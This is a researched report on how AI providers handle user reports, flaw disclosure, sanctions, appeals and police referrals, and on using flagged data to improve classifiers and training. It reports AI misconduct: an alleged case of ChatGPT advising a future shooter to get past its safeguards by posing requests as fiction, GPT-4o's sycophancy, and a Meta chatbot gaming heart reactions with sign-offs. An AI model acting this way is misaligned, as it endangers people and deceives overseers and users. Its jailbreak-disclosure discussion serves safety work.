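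Twenty reports from one account on one day can't establish OpenAI's usual response rate, and the company may have grouped them as duplicates. The reports also concerned the model's outputs, and Article 16's duty to reply may not cover those. But a 13-year-old who had just reported a suicide note wouldn't know that, and the current form promises an acknowledgement without distinguishing outputs from other content. Getting no reply also gives users little reason to report again.

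Ordinary platforms act on reports from specialists much more often. Better Internet for Kids reports that Point de Contact, a French hotline with trusted-flagger status, sent 29,640 notifications in 2025 and that platforms removed 97% of the content. Such organisations presumably choose their cases carefully and know what information a platform needs, so reports from the public probably have a lower success rate.

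The category a reporter chooses can also determine whether a platform removes the content. Gao and colleagues cite an audit of X by Li Qiwei and others, who posted 50 AI-generated nude images in 2024 and reported them. Within about a day, X had removed all 25 images reported as copyright violations, but by the end of the three-week study it had removed none of the 25 reported as non-consensual nudity. American copyright law gave X a legal reason to act quickly, which X's own policy did not. The difference is a strong argument for the Take It Down Act's deadline, at least for published images.

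Large platforms still struggle with notices even where the DSA clearly applies. KPMG's review of audits under the Act lists Article 16, which covers these notices, among the recurring challenges. AI companies may have the same problems, with the added difficulty that much of what users report is the company's own output.

### Malicious and unfounded reports

People also misuse reporting. A man might report his former wife's shared conversations out of spite, or a business might try to get a competitor's chatbot removed. Software agents could make such misuse easier by filing reports in bulk, which Anthropic prohibits.

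The provider has some protection against false reports because it can usually read the conversation. A false claim that a shared recipe contains a threat should fail as soon as someone opens the link. According to its 2024 report under the DSA, OpenAI checks reported content against its own policies first and considers the law only if the content complies with them. A valid report can therefore succeed even if it cites the wrong law, but citing a law won't make a baseless report succeed. It is harder to catch someone who borrows a partner's unlocked phone, creates a real violation and then reports it.

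OpenAI may act against people who submit "manifestly unfounded notices". Anthropic may stop processing notices from people who frequently submit them, after a warning. Anthropic's wording closely follows Article 23 of the DSA, which requires online platforms to have such a rule. The word "manifestly" matters because a parent who honestly mistakes a legal story for a criminal one shouldn't lose the right to report.

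The Take It Down Act has weaker protection against abusive removal requests. It requires a statement of good faith but sets no specific penalty for a false request, and it protects platforms that remove legal material in good faith. Platforms have 48 hours to decide, which gives them an obvious incentive to remove material before checking the request. Civil liberties groups warned that powerful people would use the Act against criticism, and President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use it "for myself too".

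Identity checks reduce false reports but also stop some real ones. Google's selfie requirement makes it difficult to complain in someone else's name, but it also excludes minors and anyone reluctant to give the company a picture of their face. OpenAI's option to report without signing in is more open to abuse. For shared conversations, OpenAI's approach is probably better, because a reviewer can judge many of them without knowing who complained. Complaints about consent are different, because only the person in the picture can say whether they gave it.

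### Researchers who find flaws

When a researcher reports that a certain phrase makes a chatbot ignore its safeguards, the report concerns a flaw in the model rather than anyone's misconduct. Thousands of users could exploit the flaw, and it may exist in several companies' models. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argued that AI companies handle such reports much worse than the software industry handles security bugs.

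"In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough" proposes a standard report form that includes details such as the model version, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it violates. Providers would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, not only security holes, and would promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow agreed rules. A shared coordination centre would pass each report to every company whose models might have the same problem.

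Providers have adopted parts of this. Anthropic has a public disclosure policy and form for security vulnerabilities, and runs private programmes that pay people for finding flaws, including in its models. It also has a public form for reporting "universal jailbreaks", techniques that consistently get past its safeguards across many harmful questions. The form covers only jailbreaks that elicit information on biological threats. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards, but only to researchers it had vetted, who had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

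The legal protection is patchier. Anthropic's usage policy forbids people to bypass its safeguards without prior authorisation, with no general exception for those who do so to report a weakness. Read literally, this means that an uninvited researcher who finds a universal jailbreak violates the policy, even though Anthropic thanks people for submitting them. OpenAI's ban on "unsolicited safety testing" creates the same problem. Neither company gains much from threatening researchers who report promptly and harm nobody, and a short exemption in each policy would remove the legal risk.

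The existing programmes also favour catastrophic and security-related flaws, such as jailbreaks for biological weapons. Someone who found that several chatbots readily wrote hateful essays in Persian would have a strong case for a flaw report, but not the kind of flaw these programmes favour. They would probably have to explain the problem to each company separately, through its general form or email address.

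## Human review, sanctions, appeals and referrals to the police

When a flag or complaint reaches the provider, someone has to decide whether the user broke the policy and what to do about it. The provider might warn the man who wanted to frighten his neighbour, close his account or report him to the police. Providers seldom contact the police, but decisions about whether to do so have become the most disputed part of enforcement since a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026.

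### Review and decision

OpenAI described its review process in its April 2026 statement on community safety. Trained staff look at the flagged message, the conversation around it and the account's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, give it a low priority, find a violation or escalate the case for more detailed review. In the case of the letter, they would see the photo of the house and the week of rewording as well as the last message.

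OpenAI's reviewers also consider whether the user may carry out an act of violence, which is a different question from whether the user broke a rule. Someone who writes fifty insulting messages about a colleague violates the ban on harassment but may not be dangerous. Asking when a former employer's office closes breaks no rule, but the user could be dangerous if he had talked about revenge the day before.

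It is unclear how many flags a person reviews. The April statement describes human review as the normal next step, but OpenAI's page on content moderation says only that its team "may review" flagged content.

OpenAI says it may notify users of an enforcement action and give details and reasons. Google sends a notice in the product, by email or both. If a notice names only a category, such as "violence", a novelist with 300 conversations has to guess which one led to the action, which makes it hard to write a convincing appeal.

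### The range of sanctions

Providers can do much more than ban people. The table lists the main responses, from mild to severe.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Warning | Anthropic warns users when it believes their prompts violate its policy |
| Limit on sharing | OpenAI can disable a shared link or hide a custom GPT |
| Ending or removing a conversation | ChatGPT can end a chat that fixates on violence |
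| Temporary pause | OpenAI suspends access for 24 hours when someone seeks material that sexualises children |
| Restriction on AI products | Google may limit the use of its generative AI after repeated violations |
| Ban | OpenAI can close the account and the same user's other accounts |
| Restriction on a wider account | Google may also restrict the user's Google account |
| Referral | The provider informs NCMEC or the police |

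When deciding how to respond to a violation, OpenAI considers legal requirements, the severity of the violation and the user's record. Legal requirements leave it the least discretion. It must report apparent CSAM, for example, even if the user has never broken a rule before. Severity can also outweigh a clean record. OpenAI has a "zero-tolerance policy" for using its tools to assist violence, and aims to revoke access immediately when it finds an offence that merits a ban.

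Repetition matters more for lesser violations. Google reserves restrictions for repeated violations. A restriction can be unusually harsh, because a Google account may also hold someone's email, family photos and work documents. Replacing an email address that a bank and an employer use takes much longer than switching from Claude to another chatbot, which someone can do the same afternoon.

According to Anthropic's support page on warnings and appeals, people banned from a personal account for violating the usage policy can still log in to export their data or delete the account, although the violation may limit what they can export.

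OpenAI has added steps between a refusal and a ban. In November 2026 it announced a 24-hour suspension, which comes with a message that explains the consequences and directs the person to specialist support. Newsroom America reports that this support stays available during the suspension. OpenAI consulted two child-protection organisations, Protect Children and the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, and researchers at the universities of Kent and Tasmania. It also drew on an independently evaluated trial of deterrent messages.

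A one-day suspension looks lenient compared with OpenAI's immediate ban on accounts it reports to NCMEC. The two penalties presumably address different conduct, since a typed request need not involve any image. There is a reasonable case for treating the request more gently, because someone stopped by a warning at the first attempt may call a helpline, while someone who loses their account may download an open-weight model instead. But a determined offender can return the next day, having learned which wording to avoid.

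OpenAI can also inform a teenager's parents. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI Will Start Notifying Parents*, reported in July that OpenAI would notify parents with linked accounts about violations of the rules on violence. Constantin adds that OpenAI sends the alert when it deactivates the teenager's account, and is working on alerts for temporary pauses. Unlike OpenAI, a parent can lock away a gun or take the child to a doctor. However, the alert reaches only families with linked accounts, and it is less likely to help if the parent is the person the teenager is angry with.

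### Violations in a developer's product

If the violation happens in another company's app, the provider usually has an agreement only with the developer. Anthropic bases its warnings to developers on thresholds for the total number of violations across their entire account. If a homework app with 100,000 pupils sends Anthropic 200 requests for threatening messages, Anthropic sees one customer with 200 violations.

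OpenAI's safety identifiers are codes for an app's individual end users. If pupils misused a school's app, the codes could show whether 200 pupils had each tried once or two pupils had tried 100 times each. In the second case, OpenAI could block those two codes and leave the app running for everyone else. Anthropic's developer interface has an optional field for a similar user ID.

The developer still has to handle much of the enforcement and any appeal. The provider knows the pupil only by a code, so it can't email them to explain the block or ask for their side. The pupil can't use Anthropic's appeal form either, because it requires people to log in with the banned account. To contest the block, the pupil has to persuade the developer, who may then have to persuade the provider. The pupil can also evade the block by signing up to the app again, unless the developer ties the code to something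 stable, such as a school login.

Anthropic sometimes puts an organisation on hold because of unusual activity, even when an individual member's account is in good standing. The member can see which organisation is on hold and request a review. One employee's misuse could therefore interrupt the work of colleagues who know nothing about it, and the hold doesn't show them who was responsible.

### Appeals

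OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all let people appeal. OpenAI takes appeals by email or through its support service and reconsiders the case in light of any new information. Google includes an appeal link in the restriction notice. Anthropic's appeal form goes to its Safeguards team, which enforces its policy. The company warns that replies are taking longer than usual.

An appeal is most useful when the user can supply a missing fact, such as a security tester's written permission from a client. It is less likely to succeed when the user disputes the meaning of "hateful behavior", because the company that wrote the rule also decides the appeal. In the EU, people can take some decisions to an independent dispute settlement body under the Digital Services Act. That right covers decisions by online platforms, so someone OpenAI bans over a private chat may not have it.

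Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many appeals it receives and how many succeed. The newest figures are in its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The older ones come from its *Platform Security* (2025), *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and January 2026 update. The appeal figures for late 2025 are from *Public Data. Public Sources* by No AI Lockout, a campaign site that collects such disclosures.

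| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Successful appeals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The almost eightfold rise in Anthropic's bans in the first half of 2026 doesn't show that harmful use rose as much. The total includes accounts that broke the terms of service or the rules on supported regions, so it counts people who signed up from a country where Claude isn't available along with people who planned an attack. One person can also open thousands of accounts. Anthropic's description of the figure mentioned only the usage policy in August 2025, but the broader description was in place by January 2026, before the jump, so a change of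 definition can't easily explain it.

The total suggests that software makes most of these decisions. Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each, the company would need more than 650 people working eight-hour shifts, seven days a week, to review bans alone.

The success rate of appeals tripled at the same time, which could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it reviewed appeals more generously. The true rate may be higher than 10.6%, because the company might not have decided some of June's appeals until July or later. The error rate for all bans can't be calculated from these figures. Successful appeals amounted to only 0.4% of bans, but if the accounts whose owners never appealed were wrongly banned at the same 10.6% rate, there would have been about 1.2 million wrongful bans in six months. The real number is probably much lower, since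 people running batches of spam accounts have little reason to appeal, though some innocent users don't appeal either.

Social networks and other online platforms in the EU reverse decisions much more often than Anthropic does. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, reports that users contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own procedures and won about 30% of the time. Many of those decisions removed a post or made it less visible, and restoring a post is easier than readmitting a user, so the comparison is a weak reason to think that Anthropic rejects too many appeals. No AI Lockout complains that ordinary users get "a form and silence" while people who attract public attention sometimes have their cases reviewed again. Anthropic could answer part of that complaint by publishing how long appeals take and what the successful ones were about.

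OpenAI's headline transparency figures include neither bans nor appeals. Its spreadsheets for the EU count enforcement actions, but these counts are easy to misinterpret. The company files warnings under "suspension", according to its guide to the 2025 data, so adding up the suspensions would overstate how many people lost access. It also counts each action separately, so adding up all the actions would overstate how many items broke the rules. For example, if OpenAI unshares one conversation and closes the owner's account, the spreadsheet shows two actions for one piece of content.

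### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed five students and a teacher at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She also killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home and wounded more than two dozen people at the school, according to CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026). She then killed herself.

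OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. It told CKOM, a Canadian radio station, that automated tools and human investigators had identified the account in June 2025. It banned the account for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*.

Much of what the public first learned about OpenAI's internal review came from the Wall Street Journal. According to a summary of the newspaper's report by The Peak, a Canadian news site, the chats described several scenarios involving gun violence, and some employees thought they showed an intention to commit it. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. A law firm published that piece,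 which also relies on the Journal.

OpenAI's standard for a referral at the time was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company said it had found no credible or imminent planning. A user could presumably describe shootings repeatedly without meeting that standard, as long as she never mentioned a real place or date. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026).

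After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police announced her name, according to the Lethbridge Herald (2026). The company then gave that account to the police too. OpenAI's detection and review had flagged her months before she killed. The failures came afterwards, when its leaders chose not to tell anyone and its systems didn't recognise her when she returned.

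Canadian politicians reacted angrily. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the reports "profoundly disturbing". Evan Solomon, the federal minister for AI, summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa and complained afterwards that they had brought no "substantial new safety protocols". The justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened regulation if the company didn't change. Later that week, OpenAI promised to change in a letter to Solomon. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) describes the ministers' response.

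In the letter, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now helped to assess difficult cases, and that the company could refer a case even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. O'Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

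O'Leary, writing about two weeks after the shooting, said OpenAI had loosened the criteria "several months ago", which places the change before the shooting. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reported that the company hadn't answered when asked for the exact date. The date matters because OpenAI might have found the shooter's account in time if it had applied the new criteria to old bans as soon as it adopted them. Sam Altman, the chief executive, later agreed to review previously flagged cases under the new standard.

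Solomon still wanted a detailed plan and "greater clarity about how human review decisions are made", according to Tumbler RidgeLines' *Would open communication from Open AI have helped prevent this tragedy?* Altman wrote in a letter to the town that he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI hadn't alerted the police, AI Directory reported.

In September, the American magazine Mother Jones described some of the conversations. According to Winnipeg Free Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), the magazine reported that ChatGPT had vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom, and had allegedly advised Van Rootselaar to get round its safeguards by presenting her requests as fiction. The magazine didn't describe its sources. If the account is right, the shooting also raises the question of why the model gave those replies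 at all, which no referral rule can answer.

### The current criteria and the 200 referrals

According to OpenAI's April 2026 statement, reviewers escalate cases with signs of potentially serious real-world harm. A smaller group of cases then gets an in-depth investigation that uses structured criteria to assess the risk. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

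That wording is close to the old standard, although it no longer requires the harm to be serious and physical. The larger change is in the evidence OpenAI needs. Under the flexible criteria, a person who keeps describing a school shooting could qualify without naming a school. But OpenAI hasn't published the structured criteria, so outsiders can't predict which cases will qualify. Both standards depend on the word "imminent", and OpenAI's reading of that word led it not to alert the police in 2025.

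On 30 October OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or just over two a day. By comparison, it sends NCMEC about 700 reports a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company didn't give a figure for any earlier quarter or say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests or how many users they involved. Without an earlier figure, we can't tell whether referrals have increased since Tumbler Ridge.

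OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The authorities accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

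His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. That would be a serious omission, because "How would I do it?" reads very differently after a chatbot has proposed the plot of a thriller. The dates imply that he was detained around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made the referral before the third quarter began, and the case can't be one of the 200.

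Referrals are separate from the requests that governments send to OpenAI. A referral can start an investigation, whereas police who send a request are usually already investigating. From January to June 2026, the company counted 146 government requests for the content of users' data, 620 for other information and 28 emergency requests.

### Where to set the threshold

The case for referring more people to the police is that officers can check whether someone has guns, talk to the family and look up earlier complaints, which a provider can't do. A ban without a referral can make matters worse, because the provider stops seeing what the person writes and nobody else has started looking. Some OpenAI employees who read Van Rootselaar's chats thought the police should know about them.

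But most people who write about violence never commit any. A mistaken referral can bring armed officers to the home of a crime novelist or a teenager with a dark sense of humour, and such visits can go badly wrong when the person is in a mental health crisis. In the Brazilian case, the referral may have saved a child's life if the accusation is true, but if it is false, a father spent nearly eight weeks in custody because of half a conversation.

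A lower threshold could also discourage people from seeking help. Some new mothers have frightening, unwanted thoughts of harming their babies, which are usually a symptom of anxiety and not a sign of intent. A mother who expects a chatbot to report her may never describe these thoughts to it, and so never get its advice to see a doctor. This harm is hard to measure because people who keep quiet leave no record. But an attack that a provider could have reported gets heavy news coverage, so public pressure will tend to lower the threshold, whether or not that is better overall.

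Therapists in California have faced a similar problem since *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), because they must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. But a therapist has met the patient and can ask more questions before warning anyone, whereas OpenAI's reviewers are judging a stranger from text that might be fiction.

Much of the disagreement depends on the share of accounts like Van Rootselaar's whose owners go on to attack someone, which nobody has published. If it is one in 1,000, referring them all would produce 999 mistaken referrals for every real attacker. That is worthwhile if a missed attack does more than 999 times as much harm as a mistaken referral, and after eight murders many people would say that it does. If the share is one in a million, far fewer people would support referring them all, and the police would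 struggle to find the real threat among the reports. OpenAI could begin to estimate the share by following up the cases it has referred, if the police tell it what they found.

Short of calling the police, OpenAI can pause an account or alert a teenager's parents. In April it said that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact who could receive notifications when the user may need support. These options suit someone who seems distressed and has no apparent plan, but they would be a poor choice for someone who has named a victim and a date.

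Canadians also disagree about who should decide when conversations are reported to the police. Eby argued that AI companies shouldn't set their own thresholds and called for a national standard, according to RED FM's *The Tumbler Ridge shooter had another Chat GPT account*. Geist, a law professor, wanted more transparency from the companies instead of more reports to the police. CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic, describes a third approach that Solomon and Altman reportedly discussed, in which Canadian experts would assess flagged conversations and decide whether to notify the police.

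Eby has a good point about accountability. OpenAI's leaders made the decision in June 2025 under a rule that no legislature had approved, and another provider could have decided the same case differently. But a legal duty with heavy fines would encourage companies to report anything doubtful, and NCMEC already receives many reports that the police can't use. Expert review would reduce that risk and add clinical knowledge, but it would also cause some delay and expose private conversations to more people. A standard would be easier to write if legislators knew how often referrals turn out to be justified. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes that it hasn't committed to including referral counts by country.

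## How flagged and reported material is used to reduce later harm

Banning a user who asked a chatbot for a letter to frighten his neighbour doesn't stop the chatbot from writing the same letter for someone else. To prevent that, the provider has to change its filters, its model or its rules. Some changes take minutes and others take months, and the quickest ones tend to cover the fewest cases.

### From a confirmed violation to a fix

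The quickest fix is to add an entry to a blocklist, which stops only content that matches its entries. Once a reviewer has confirmed that an image is abusive, the provider can store its fingerprint and block later copies, as OpenAI does with CSAM that its own staff have found. The provider can also add web addresses and distinctive phrases to a blocklist.

A provider can also lower the threshold at which a classifier flags a message, or edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. In July 2025, xAI edited Grok's system prompt to remove the instructions behind its antisemitic posts. These changes require no training, but they affect every user at once. A lower threshold for threats would flag more messages from crime novelists, and an instruction to avoid angry letters could stop the model from helping a tenant complain about a broken boiler.

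Retraining a classifier is slower because people have to label examples first. For the letter, they would need examples of angry but lawful complaints as well as threats, so that the classifier learns to tell them apart.

The provider can also add examples to the chatbot's own safety training. Trainers might pair the man's request with a better answer, such as an offer to help him write a firm but civil complaint. This changes what the model writes rather than what a filter blocks, so it can also help with open-weight models that people run without filters. But the provider then has to test the whole model again, because the new training could make it refuse harmless requests.

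A regression test is a saved set of prompts that the provider runs on each new version to check that an old problem hasn't returned. The test doesn't fix the problem, but without it a later update could undo the repair before anyone noticed. A test for threatening letters needs to include requests for many different ones, because a model could learn to refuse one request and still write the rest.

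Rewriting the policy is usually the slowest response to misuse. Anthropic added sections on hacking in 2025 and on deceptive campaigns in 2026, after seeing people misuse its models in those ways. A new rule won't change what the chatbot writes until the company also updates the chatbot's training or filters.

### How OpenAI retrained its classifier in 2022

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built an early version of the text classifier behind its moderation endpoint. OpenAI has since replaced that classifier, but the paper is still a useful account of how a provider can use its own traffic to improve its filter.

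The main difficulty was that violations were rare. Only 0.04% of the user prompts the researchers sampled involved self-harm, and 0.017% contained hateful threats. Random sampling would have found few examples to label, so the researchers used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose the examples that people label next.

1. The researchers took a large random sample of production traffic, masked personal information and scored the text with the latest classifier.
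2. They selected examples for labelling in three ways. They picked some at random, some because they scored above a threshold in a category, and some because their score was close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.
3. They combined these examples and adjusted the mix so that common types of traffic didn't crowd out the rest. A type with 100 times as many samples as another got only ten times the weight.
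4. People labelled the examples, and the researchers retrained the classifier on the enlarged dataset.

The examples that the classifier scored highly included likely violations and false alarms for the labellers to correct. The random examples were important because selecting only by score would miss violations that the classifier confidently scored as harmless.

A labeller who marked every prompt as free of self-harm would be right 99.96% of the time but miss every real case, so overall accuracy was a poor measure of label quality. Auditors therefore checked ten examples that labellers had marked as violations in each category, and ten that the classifier had scored above 50%. To find older mistakes, the researchers split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. Auditors then checked a random portion of the examples where a model's prediction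 differed from the existing label. If more than 30% of those labels were wrong, people relabelled all the examples with such a mismatch.

The researchers then compared active learning with random selection. Both methods started with 6,000 public examples and added about 2,000 more from a pool of 500,000 in each of three rounds. About 40% of the examples that active learning selected contained a violation, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. For hateful threats the shares were 0.67% and 0.03%, so a batch of 2,000 would contain about 13 with active learning and, on average, fewer than one with random selection. Active learning also improved the classifier more in every category.

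In a separate experiment, the researchers tested the value of real traffic by training three classifiers. The first was trained on about 90,000 public examples, the second on those plus 69,000 synthetic examples, and the third on all of those plus 60,000 labelled production examples. The scores below summarise precision across all levels of recall, where 1 is perfect.

| Category | Public examples | Synthetic examples added | Production examples added too |
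|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The scores in the final column look good partly because the test examples also came from OpenAI's traffic. That is the right test for OpenAI, but another company might gain less from the same data. The third classifier also had more training examples overall, which would probably have helped a little whatever their source. The scores measure how well the classifiers detect harmful text, but how much less of it people received depended on what OpenAI and its customers did with the flags.

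Training on violations can also make a classifier flag harmless text that mentions certain groups. Earlier versions of OpenAI's classifier labelled the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. In one public dataset, 17 of the 21 examples containing "all immigrants" were hateful, so a classifier could learn to flag the phrase regardless of the rest of the sentence. OpenAI reduced the problem by adding artificial sentences that made the same rude remarks about groups of people and about objects such as a black blanket. Training only on confirmed violations, without similar harmless text, would make this bias worse.

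None of the three selection methods relied on user reports, although OpenAI may have used reports elsewhere. Providers have since published a lot about building classifiers. Anthropic, for example, has described using written rules to generate training examples. Providers have said less about what happens to a report after a reviewer upholds it. OpenAI promises on its content moderation page to "continuously monitor and refine" its policies, processes and tools, but doesn't explain how a report leads to a change.

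### Why approval is a poor safety signal

Feedback can also influence the chatbot directly. OpenAI first trains a model on examples of ideal answers. It then has the model write its own answers, rates them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness and safety, and can include whether users liked the answer.

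User ratings are a bad guide to safety because the person who breaks a rule is often pleased with the result. For example, a man who asks for a letter to frighten his neighbour would give a thumbs-up to a frightening letter and a thumbs-down to a refusal. The neighbour, who would suffer the harm, doesn't get to rate the response.

OpenAI had trouble with this kind of signal in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT, made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial but had together weakened the main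 reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's tests before release missed the update's sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific launch test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. That user trial was a weak check because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model that has learned to win approval should score well on those.

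OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the system prompt late that night, then began restoring the previous model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It also started adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to let behaviour problems block a release. User ratings had helped cause the problem. User feedback may also have helped reveal it, because it was one of the signals OpenAI monitored that weekend.

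A Meta experiment gives cleaner evidence because the researchers varied how much weight user approval carried in training. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which answers from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a "Love" (heart) reaction. Only about one message in 1,000 received one. They then used the model's predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety.

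When the reward gave hearts a small weight, the chatbot received 9.7% more of them in a live test. Tripling the weight raised the increase to 28%. Safety scores fell by a similar amount in both versions, and helpfulness fell further in the second. The predictor sometimes penalised justified refusals, and filtering its training data barely helped. When the researchers optimised too strongly for the reward, the chatbot began ending its answers with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so these sign-offs earned hearts without making the chatbot any more useful.

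But people don't always prefer flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than the alternatives. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants if anything disliked a chatbot that researchers had made more sycophantic than usual. These results are compatible if people enjoy some agreement but find too much irritating. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences and found that the strongest preferences for validating answers often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

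Sycophancy has other causes. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models at each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Removing user ratings from training therefore probably wouldn't eliminate sycophancy. But the paper studied the training recipes of open models, not live ratings of the kind OpenAI added, so its results don't rule out those ratings as a cause.

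For safety, a thumbs-down is more useful as a reason to review a conversation than as a direct training signal. A reviewer can decide whether the answer was harmful or the user was annoyed by a justified refusal, and only the reviewed cases need to go into training.

### When users have opted out of training

A provider may train on a flagged conversation even if the user has turned off the setting that allows training on their chats. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms let users opt out, with two exceptions. The company could still train on conversations flagged for safety review, to detect harmful content, enforce its policies or advance its safety research. It could also train on material the user had given feedback on. OpenAI likewise told users in 2025 that if they rated an answer, it might train on the whole conversation, even if they had opted out.

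Providers have a good reason to exempt flagged chats from training opt-outs. Otherwise, people who planned to break the rules could opt out first, and the provider's classifiers would learn mainly from careless offenders. But when violations are rare, most flags can be wrong, so an exception for every flag could take in mostly innocent conversations. Some of these are valuable training examples for reducing false flags, but a novelist who opted out to protect an unpublished manuscript may still object.

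The exception for feedback is harder to justify when someone is reporting harm. A girl who reports a dangerous diet plan may have discussed her illness in the same chat, and she probably wants the company to fix the answer, not keep her medical history for training. A provider could ask for separate permission when she files the report, or train only on a rewritten version of the exchange.

### What the law allows with abuse material

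A provider that finds CSAM can't add it to an ordinary training set, because possessing it is a crime in most countries. American law treats written descriptions differently, so OpenAI's 2022 classifier could have a text category for sexual content involving minors.

For images, providers rely on substitutes such as fingerprints, classifiers from partner organisations, and nudity detectors. OpenAI also removes abuse material from its training data so that its models are less likely to learn to produce it, and reports the material it confirms. An image generator might still produce abuse images by combining what it has learned from lawful pictures of children and of naked adults.

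The law also makes it hard to tell whether a safeguard works. A company can test whether its generator will undress an adult, and separately whether it draws children, but has to infer what would happen if someone asked for both. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledged that companies were "legally blocked" from testing a model's ability to produce CSAM, extreme pornography or intimate images made without consent, or faced serious legal risk if they did. Developers therefore couldn't verify that their fixes worked.

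The Crime and Policing Act 2026 addresses this by letting ministers create a legal defence for testers they authorise, a power that took effect on 29 June 2026. According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation could become authorised testers. The government can attach conditions, charge fees and make some breaches a crime punishable by a fine. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records the argument that testing would let a company find weaknesses and "design out harmful outputs".

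Companies can rely on the Act's testing defence only after ministers make regulations, with Parliament's approval, and authorise each tester. The defence is for testing what a technology can produce, so it doesn't obviously allow a company to keep the resulting images and train a classifier on them. An American provider with staff or servers in the United States would presumably still need to consider American law. The Act also makes it an offence to make or possess a model optimised to produce CSAM. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet explains that the offence targets offenders who adapt models for this purpose, not developers whose general models they misuse.

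OpenAI has asked for similar protection in the United States and supported a New York bill that would cover responsible testing and reporting. The case for a narrow exemption is strong because offenders already test these models without permission. Strict limits on who may run the tests are also reasonable, since a successful test produces new abuse material that someone has to store securely or destroy.

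### Warning other companies

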